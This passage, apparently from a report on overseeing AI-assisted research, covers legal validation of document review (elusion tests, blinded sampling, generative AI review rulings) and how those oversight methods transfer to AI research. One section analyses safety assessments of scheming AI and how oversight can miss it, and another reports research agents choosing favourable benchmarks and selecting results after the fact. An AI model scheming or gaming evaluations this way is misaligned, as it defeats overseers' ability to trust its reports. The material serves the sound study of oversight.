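| Share of documents people read | 1.9% | 100% |

The difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall wasn't statistically significant. Cormack had worked on one of the two systems, and he and his coauthor picked these two teams out of eleven because they seemed most likely to beat manual review. The results therefore show that technology-assisted review can beat people who read everything, but they don't show that it usually does.

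Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65% of these to be plain mistakes, including an email whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. In another 31%, the reviewer had misinterpreted the request, and only 4% were debatable.

The following year, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, became the first judge to approve TAR. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Peck (2012) called it "judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases". Lawyers still had to design a suitable process, test its quality and keep the cost in proportion to the case. The plaintiffs complained in *Plaintiff Objections* (2012) that Peck hadn't required formal evidence of reliability, and cited TREC as the source of proper standards.

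The defendant had been willing to disclose the labelled documents it used to test the software (its control set), except for privileged ones. In a passage reprinted on Mondaq, Peck wrote that such openness reduces fears of a "black box", and he urged lawyers in later cases to at least discuss making similar disclosures.

By March 2015, Peck considered it "black letter law", or settled law, that courts would let a producing party use TAR if it wanted to. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A*, Peck (2015) approved a protocol that the two sides had negotiated and attached it to the opinion to help lawyers in later cases. Courts had not settled how much a party must reveal about its training documents. Peck didn't have to decide this because the parties had already agreed on what to disclose, as K&L Gates' *Magistrate Judge Peck Addresses TAR, Provides Insight on Important Issues* (2015) explains.

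### The elusion test

Neither opinion set a general standard for measuring what the software had missed. The simplest way to measure this is to read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that turns out to be relevant is called the elusion rate.

Suppose a company finds 1,800 relevant documents and discards 100,000. A lawyer reads a random 1,500 of the discarded ones and finds three that are relevant. The elusion rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which suggests that the company missed about 200 relevant documents. The estimated recall is

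1,800 / (1,800 + 200) = 90%.

But an estimate based on only three relevant documents is imprecise. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%, so the company may have missed between 41 and 583 relevant documents, and its recall could be anywhere from about 75% to 98%. A lawyer could truthfully report an elusion rate accurate to within half a percentage point, and the opponent still wouldn't know whether a quarter of the relevant documents were missing.

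If the lawyer finds no relevant documents in a random sample of the discarded ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share that is relevant. When a share *p* of the discarded documents is relevant, the chance that *n* random ones include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So a checker who finds no errors in *n* random items can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*.

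If the lawyer reads 1,500 discarded documents and finds no relevant ones, the limit is 0.2%, or 200 missed documents, which shows only that recall is at least 90%. To show that recall is at least 95%, the lawyer would have to read about 3,200 discarded documents and find no relevant ones.

In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described the test as a way to learn the "known unknowns". The court added that lawyers would sometimes rather not know, because the answer can be bad.

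### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The elusion test samples only unread documents, so it can't detect mistakes people made when they rejected documents they had read. This is a larger flaw than small samples, because people read and reject many documents in the common version of technology-assisted review (TAR).

Another judge in the same district had dealt with this in January 2018. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered a more complete test. Grossman served as special master, a neutral expert whom the court appoints to handle disputes. Under the order, a company that uses TAR has to validate its review as follows:

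1. It draws 500 random documents from those it marked as relevant, 500 from those that people read and rejected, and 2,000 from those that nobody read.
2. It mixes all 3,000 together and removes any sign of where each came from or how anyone labelled it.
3. A lawyer who knows the case labels every document.
4. The opponent receives a table of the labels, a recall estimate, and a copy of every relevant document that the review had missed, except privileged ones.
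5. The two sides discuss whether the review is complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can appeal to the court.

A company that relies only on human readers has to pass the same kind of test, with 2,500 documents from the rejected ones.

Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, shows how much the method matters in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Forrest's invented example has five million documents:

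| | Marked relevant | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column and assumes that people made no mistakes. It gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. With all three columns, recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

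Forrest chose numbers that make the gap large, but real reviews have had large gaps too. In a 2024 study that Grossman co-wrote, the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons. In one review, estimated recall was 91% by elusion and 55% with the fuller sample.

More recently, courts have required the fuller method over a company's objections. In April 2025, the judge in a lawsuit over insulin prices ordered the Broiler Chicken protocol. The judge was reluctant to impose the other side's method on the defendant, but feared that the defendant's elusion-based plan would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". According to Forrest, the court in a case against Uber had also rejected a test based only on elusion.

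### Who labels the sample

Under Gilbert's order, the company's own side still labels the sample, and the lawyer who does this may even have worked on the original review. Blinding prevents that lawyer from favouring documents the company had already marked as relevant, but the lawyer can still interpret the whole request too narrowly. The opponent gets copies of only the missed documents that the lawyer labels relevant, so it doesn't see the ones the lawyer wrongly labels irrelevant.

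A few such labels can change the result. In the example with 100,000 discarded documents, suppose the sample contains six relevant ones and the lawyer recognizes three. The lawyer would estimate recall at 90%, when correct labels would give 82%.

Honest graders can also disagree widely. Grossman and Cormack describe a study in which new teams reviewed documents that Verizon had given the US Department of Justice. One team's recall was 77% when measured against a senior lawyer's rulings but 49% against the original selection.

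One remedy is to let the opponent see some of the irrelevant documents. DISCO, which sells document review software, reports that in July 2026, in a case between the Federal Trade Commission and Uber, a California court ordered Uber to hand over a sample of the training documents it had labelled irrelevant. The two sides had no agreement on transparency, and the agency had challenged the tool's results specifically. Seeing the sample lets an opponent check the labels directly, but companies resist sharing these documents because they may be private and have nothing to do with the case.

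### How much recall is enough

Gilbert's order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review. But no recall score proves that a review is adequate or inadequate, partly because experts disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite an estimate by Ellen Voorhees that a search system can't realistically do better than 65% recall at 65% precision, because that is how well human assessors agree with each other.

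Few other courts have given a number. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law journal article, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues complain that federal courts haven't defined successful discovery often or generally enough for anyone to measure their own work against it. Three of the five authors work at Relativity, which sells review software.

Litigants also fight over sample size. In a 2024 dispute that Sidley describes, plaintiffs suing OpenAI wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and OpenAI offered 95% with a margin of five. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' terms require about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's about 385. The parties also disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion.

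Recall gives every document equal weight, although some matter far more than others. In the Enron exercise, the senior lawyer ruled that automatic full-mailbox warnings were relevant to the request about destroying documents because the warnings told employees to delete messages. A review could miss a hundred of these warnings without harming anyone's case, but a single email about shredding might decide the case.

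Gilbert therefore ordered the parties to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or merely repeated what the opponent already had. If the sample suggests that many important, non-duplicate documents are still missing, the company has to continue its review and repeat the test. The rule is sensible, but a random sample can easily miss a single important email.

### Generative AI in 2025 and 2026

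Generative AI tools don't need labelled examples. The user describes what is relevant in a prompt, and the model reads each document and returns a decision, a reason and quotations. At the start of 2026, the law firm Winston & Strawn found no legal authority that declared this method reasonable for deciding relevance (*Guardrails Before Greenlights*, 2026). In December 2025, a UK tribunal declined to require or forbid AI review in a case against Meta, but accepted it as an aid to human reviewers under rigorous checks.

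The first US decision came that summer, in an antitrust case against LinkedIn. The company used 25 keyword searches to narrow its files to 204,444 documents, then had Relativity's aiR make the final decisions on relevance. People checked samples from each category. Peck, by then at the law firm DLA Piper, described the ruling in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) as the first in which a federal court accepted generative AI in this role. But the plaintiffs hadn't challenged that role, so the court didn't have to decide whether the tool was accurate.

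The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people checking the AI's decisions. The court treated the request as "discovery on discovery" and refused it. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) reports that such requests require a "specific deficiency" rather than "mere speculation". ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only LinkedIn had the data to measure elusion, so the plaintiffs would have to find a gap in what they received before they could learn how much was missing.

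The plaintiffs also failed to stop LinkedIn from running keyword searches before the AI review, but the court ordered the two sides to discuss whether the 25 searches were adequate. Keyword searches can miss more relevant documents than the AI does. Forrest gives the example of keywords that find half of the relevant documents, followed by software that finds 70% of those, for an overall recall of 35%.

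A week later, a different judge in the same district approved much stricter terms in a case against the chipmaker Cerebras, because both sides had agreed to them. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a party that uses AI has to disclose the model, every prompt and any later change to a prompt. It also has to sample the documents the AI discarded, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The elusion rate is expected to be no more than 3%.

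Disclosing prompts is valuable because an opponent can spot a misreading of the request before it affects every document. The 3% threshold is much weaker than it sounds. In the example with 1,800 documents found and 100,000 discarded, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 3,000 missed documents and a recall of 37.5%. If the collection contains 2,000 relevant documents, a program that discarded everything would have an elusion rate of about 2% and would pass. Lawyers who agree on a threshold should therefore set one for recall, or at least account for how rare relevant documents are.

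Evidence on the tools themselves is promising but limited. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* examines a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave of 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. Relativity's aiR found 88% of the relevant documents, while a 24-person team using the company's older active-learning software found 64%. An elusion test had put the older method's recall at 100%, because a sample of the documents the software discarded contained no relevant ones. The team had read the missing documents and rejected them by mistake, so they were not among the discards that the test sampled.

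The elusion test, which samples the discarded documents, is better suited to review in which generative AI makes all the decisions than to the older kind. In AI-only review, people don't reject any documents before the test, so the sample can include any relevant document the tool rejected. The test still can't find relevant documents that the keywords excluded, and it doesn't check the documents the tool accepted. If some of those are irrelevant, the estimated recall will be too high.

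Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, doubts that recall and precision are enough to validate machine review. The judge in a mock hearing in March 2026 accepted generative AI review because of these scores, and Cameron objected that relying on them was "precisely the problem". For example, a model that doesn't recognize the code name of a secret project could miss every email that uses it and still have an overall recall of 90%.

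### What overseers of research can borrow

The blind sample is the easiest part to copy, because it works like blinded adjudication of disputes between AI and human reviews. An experienced reviewer would judge a mix of accepted and rejected records, including those that human checkers rejected, because the checkers' mistakes count too. The sample size and the score that triggers more work should be fixed before anyone sees the results.

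Overseers could also recruit an adversary. A lawyer for the other side has a strong reason to look for missing evidence and can start without access to the discarded documents. Forrest suggests looking for reports that the received documents mention but that the company never handed over. In a review, a second team could look for trials that the included papers cite, or that appear in a public registry, but that the review leaves out, and earn a fee for each eligible trial it finds. The team would have an easier job than the lawyer because the list of rejected abstracts is rarely confidential, so it could read the whole list. Someone neutral would still have to rule on its finds, as the special master does, because a team paid per trial will argue that doubtful ones are eligible.

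The legal standard is a poor fit for systematic reviews. A lawyer who signs a response to a discovery request certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry first, and the rules weigh completeness against cost. Recall of 80% can be acceptable partly because many relevant documents repeat each other in a way that trials don't. At 80% recall, the migraine review would lose four of its twenty trials, and losing Trial B alone would change the pooled estimate by almost one headache day a month.

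Sampling is also harder when there are so few trials to find. To be 95% sure of catching at least one of the two trials that the migraine system wrongly rejected, a checker would have to read about 1,530 of the 1,970 rejected records. The lawyer in the earlier example read slightly fewer documents out of 100,000.

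## What carries over to open-ended research

Lawyers and systematic reviewers start with a fixed question and a known set of documents to search. The sixth premise of the case for using reviews as a testbed is that lessons about oversight still hold when researchers have neither. For example, a company might ask a team of AI agents whether its next model will behave honestly once people rely on it. The agents would have to choose what to measure, invent some of the tests and decide when they have enough evidence.

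### What a review has and other research may lack

| A review has | In open-ended research | Oversight lesson that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed question | The question changes as results come in | Giving two teams the same question and comparing their conclusions |
| A protocol written in advance | Researchers often change plans for good reasons | Catching choices that someone made after seeing the results |
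| A bounded body of sources | Nobody can list every experiment the agents might have run | Estimating what the system missed from a sample of what it rejected |
| Conventional methods | The agents may invent a method | Checking each stage against a standard |
| Comparable past answers | Nobody has answered the question before | Scoring systems and overseers against a reference standard |

Oversight probably suffers most from the loss of a bounded set of sources. In the migraine review, a checker can read a random sample of the records the system rejected. Someone checking the honesty research can sample the ideas the agents wrote down and dropped, but the worst omission may be a test that none of the agents thought of.

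Without a protocol, a change of plan is also harder to interpret. If a review team switches from six-month to three-month results after seeing the data, a checker has good reason to be suspicious. If agents drop an honesty test because the model has recognized it as a test, they are doing good research. But agents that dropped the test because the results looked bad could give the same explanation.

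### The argument against transfer

Bowkis and colleagues, who proposed the kinds of substitute task that reviews can supply, also give reasons to doubt that the results would carry over. They are concerned with safety assessments, which estimate the probability that a new AI agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming either. Their argument has four main premises:

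1. Important research judgements are fuzzy and hard to supervise. Nobody can safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to run substitute tests and judge how much the results show. People can be wrong about such things for a long time. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

2. Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and reviewers can catch 80 of them. If training removes nine tenths of those 80 and none of the rest, 28 errors remain, of which reviewers can catch only eight. The work has improved, but the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 80% to 29%.

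3. Agents' errors are correlated. Agents may share weights, training data and assumptions, and the people who review their work share biases too. Some of the errors may also be unlike any a person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is taking a test.

4. Combining many correlated results can mislead even if each result is right.

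To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose ten papers each test whether the new model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the new model passes all ten and the tests are independent, someone who started at even odds should put the probability of scheming at 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models behave. It has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model passes every test. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then

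0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability of scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. Even a thousand such papers couldn't bring it below 9%, just as adding trials can't remove an error that all the trials share. Each paper could describe its own result and uncertainty correctly, and a reader who treated them as independent would still underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 90.

If the premises hold, overseers could do well on reviews, where many errors are misread numbers and missed trials, and then approve a badly flawed safety assessment. It is less clear how strong the effects are. The second premise applies to training on human approval. If developers train on automatic tests instead, the remaining errors will be ones the tests miss, which people may or may not notice. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many errors in current models' research are still relatively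 easy to catch.

### Milder forms of the same problems

Systematic reviews contain weaker versions of these problems, so experimenters can use reviews to test partial remedies. Risk-of-bias ratings leave enough room for judgment that Cochrane's own teams often disagree about them. To rate certainty, a reviewer has to weigh several kinds of doubt about a whole body of evidence, which is also the hard part of a safety assessment.

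Trials can share a flaw too. Suppose the migraine drug causes a dry mouth, so patients taking it in all three trials could guess that they weren't on placebo and reported half a headache day too few each month. The true effect would be about −0.79 days instead of −1.29. The pooling formula would still give a standard error of 0.22, because it treats the trials' errors as independent. Reviewers can deal with this only if someone notices the flaw and lowers the certainty rating.

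An experimenter could test whether overseers notice when trials share a flaw. Some overseers would see ten trials that all have the same flaw, and others would see ten trials with unrelated flaws of similar size. Overseers who understand correlated evidence should trust the pooled estimate less in the first case.

Researchers can also easily add pressure to win approval. A system could write 20 versions of a review, and a panel could pick the one it likes best. Experts would then look for errors in that version and in one chosen at random. If the second premise is right, overseers will catch a smaller share of the errors in the panel's favourite than in the random version. Picking from 20 drafts is much weaker pressure than training, so a small effect in this test could mean a larger one in training.

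Researchers could also use reviews to test a proposal by Bowkis and colleagues, in which one agent would condense a large body of research into a few new outputs that people can check, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those outputs. Reviewers already condense trials into a forest plot and a table of ratings. Experimenters could find out whether a summary that helps the second agent predict the conclusions also helps people find errors.

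A remedy that fails on systematic reviews is unlikely to work on harder research, but one that works on reviews could still fail there. Mistakes are also easier to discover in medicine, where a large new trial can show that a review was wrong. People might learn that a safety assessment was wrong only after a dangerous system was in use.

### From checked proofs to an unexplained enzyme

How much carries over probably depends on which checks could show that a result is wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* ranks checks in eight tiers. Formal proof is at the top, followed by computer-run tests and physical experiments. Human judgement and the opinions of AI models are in the bottom tiers.

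People who check a proof with Lean must still make sure the formal statement is the one they meant. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes translations into Lean in which "odd" becomes "prime", or m + 4 derivatives become m + 5, and Lean accepts the result. The paper cites a proof that no algorithm can always tell when a translation is unfaithful. Many results also have no formal version. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, and only about 42% of the main results had been formalized in Lean.

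Lean cannot show that a theorem is new or worth having. In the project described in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an agent proposed a bound as new, but the final results left it out because an existing bound was stronger.

Systematic reviews fall in the middle of the scale because anyone can compare a number with the trial report or rerun the statistics, but software can't settle whether a flaw distorted a trial's results.

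In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that AI agents had found the system "with only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

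One of the 20, from viruses that infect bacteria, had a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the enzyme's gene. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, makes several claims about it, and each needs a different kind of check.

| Claim | How to check it | Position in October 2026 |
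|---|---|---|
| The repeats exist | Look at the DNA sequence | Easy to confirm |
| The repeats are active | Measure RNA during an infection | Anthropic's scientists found distinct RNAs |
| An agent spotted them | Read the session logs | The logs support this |
| Nobody had found them before | Search the literature and ask specialists | Disputed |
| They do something useful | More laboratory work | Unknown |

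Bassi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that even the company's experts didn't know what the system does. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) covered the dispute over novelty for CNN in October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had studied such systems for a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work stored in a private Claude account. He suspected that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than the company suggested, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of taking the work.

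Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists had no access to those inputs, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*.

The logs can't resolve this dispute because they show an agent reading the sequence and remarking on the repeats, but not what the model already knew. Yoon and colleagues also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That makes it more likely that the agent recognized the pattern for itself, though the model could also have read about similar systems. With a systematic review, experimenters can at least compare the publication date with the model's training cutoff. They can't do that with an unpublished thesis, which has no publication date and won't turn up in a literature search.

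### Auditing how an agent reached its result

Several 2026 papers on research agents argue that people should audit the process as well as the output. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an evaluation of two open-source systems that write whole research papers. The evaluators found four kinds of failure: choosing favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics and selecting results after the fact. These are easy to miss in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them.

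Those records are often missing. In the *Autonomous Research Agents* survey, 83% of 24 working systems came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Just 38% had any reported method of checking that their results were new.

Complete logs can still be too long to use. In the *Formally Verified Autoresearch* project, the agent kept a register of its approaches and the platform recorded its messages and tool calls, but working out which approaches had succeeded, failed or been abandoned still took substantial review. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which an agent counts as auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, without rerunning experiments or reconstructing the reasoning from logs.

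If the standard is read literally, so that output must take far less time to check than to generate, almost no review system would pass, because a model can extract the data from a study in seconds. The standard makes more sense if "generate" means the work people would otherwise have done. Even then, checking took more than a third as long as extraction by hand in Sercombe and colleagues' test, which isn't far less.

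Some developers use other agents to check the research. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that can read a research agent's files and version history. In read-only mode, they can't alter or rerun the research. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which compares a paper's claims with its code and then runs the code. Such tools can expose claims that have no evidence behind them.

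An auditor also has to decide what to check. *Clarus* (2026) recommends light checks on low-risk intermediate results and stronger checks on results that later experiments depend on. But *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) says the worst failures often don't come from any one step, and recommends linking every claim to its evidence instead of relying on a log of steps. Celik and Al-Hashimi similarly propose a map of claims, assumptions and tests. Before each major decision, a person would have to check whatever the next stage depends on, or explicitly accept the risk of not checking it. The map would also reveal claims that support each other in a circle and have no independent evidence.

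A check can also pass without testing the author's claim. Eigner and colleagues separate that claim from the artefact that someone runs, such as a formal statement or a statistical script. A passed check certifies only the artefact. In the migraine review, the claim concerns headache days at six months. If the system filled the data table with three-month results, the software would still pool them without error. A second AI that misread the claim in the same way would agree, so agreement between AI systems isn't evidence that they checked the author's claim.

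Their remedies suit reviews well. People finalize the list of claims before any tool runs, and each tool works from the original wording. The auditor then changes one input at a time and repeats the check. If someone changes Trial B's result and the pooled estimate stays the same, the analysis never used Trial B. Eigner and colleagues demonstrated their mathematical tools on two claims, so the framework has had little testing. In general, these papers offer more designs than evidence that auditing the process improves people's decisions.

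### Which lessons transfer

Lessons that don't rely on a protocol have the best prospects.

| Lesson from reviews | Prospects elsewhere | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the errors overseers catch and their false alarms | Likely to transfer | Requires only some errors that the experimenters know about |
| Auditing items on which two sides agree | Likely to transfer | Two sides can share an error in any field |
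| Hiding who or what produced an answer | Likely to transfer | People can defer to a source in any field |
| Checking every stage | Needs modification | Overseers put checks before costly steps, because there is no standard list of stages |
| Sampling rejected items | Needs modification | Agents have to record the ideas they drop |
| Planting errors | Needs modification | Experimenters plant bad assumptions as well as wrong numbers |
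| Comparing the finished work with the plan | Tied to protocols | A changed plan may be an improvement |
| Requiring a minimum sensitivity | Tied to protocols | Without criteria, nobody can count the eligible items |

The method for measuring overseers should transfer better than the scores. An overseer who catches 60% of the errors in a systematic review may catch a much smaller share in research on honesty.

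The enzyme search shows how blinding could work without a protocol. Biologists could receive the 20 systems the agents chose, mixed with 40 of the roughly 3,480 they rejected, all in the same format and without the agents' comments. If the biologists found the rejected systems just as interesting, they would have little reason to trust the agents' selection. The test would also sample what the agents rejected, which is possible here because the agents began with a list of candidates.

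### Loosening a protocol by degrees

Experimenters could measure where oversight starts to fail by beginning with an ordinary review and removing one constraint at a time.

| Level | What people fix in advance | What the system also decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Question, outcome, eligibility criteria and analysis | Nothing beyond the usual judgements |
| 1 | Question, outcome and eligibility criteria | How to analyse the data |
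| 2 | Question and outcome | Which studies count |
| 3 | Question | Which outcomes and kinds of evidence to use |
| 4 | A broad aim, such as helping adults with frequent migraine | Which question to ask |

The difficulty is scoring, because at level 4 the system may answer a question that no published review has addressed. The experimenters need an answer to score against that stays the same at every level. They could recruit investigators who have finished a large trial but not yet published it, and keep the results sealed. The system then couldn't have seen the results in training or found them on the web. Once it had finished its research, it would learn the trial's design and predict the main result, for example that the drug prevents between 0.8 and 1.6 headache days a month. The experimenters would set the width of the range, so the system couldn't improve its chances by choosing a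 wide one.

Overseers would read the system's research and state the probability, *p*, that its prediction is right. Their score would be the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the trial's result falls inside the range and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose 70% of the predictions are right. Someone who knows only that figure and always answers 0.7 scores 0.21. An overseer who answers 0.9 for the right predictions and 0.4 for the wrong ones scores 0.055. One who answers 0.9 every time scores 0.25, which is worse than not reading the research at all. Oversight has failed at the first level where overseers no longer beat the person who always gives the average.

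Experts would do the same task at every level. If they fail at the same point as the non-experts, the research has become too hard for anyone to judge in the time available, and better tools for non-experts may not help. No overseer should see the same question at two levels, because the stricter version could reveal the faults in the looser one.

A correct prediction doesn't prove the reasoning behind it was sound, so the experimenters should also plant errors. At each level, some reviews would contain a misread number and others would rely on trials with a shared flaw. Overseers will probably stop noticing shared flaws before misread numbers, because no single passage reveals them.

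With 60 trials and five levels, the system would produce 300 pieces of research. If one non-expert spent four hours on each, at $50 an hour, the cost would be $60,000 before paying any experts. Even then, a drop in the share of correct verdicts from 80% at one level to 60% at the next would be statistically significant only about two times in three. Finding 60 suitable unpublished trials would be harder than funding the study. A first attempt might use 20 trials at levels 0, 2 and 4, enough to reveal a collapse in oversight but not a gradual decline.
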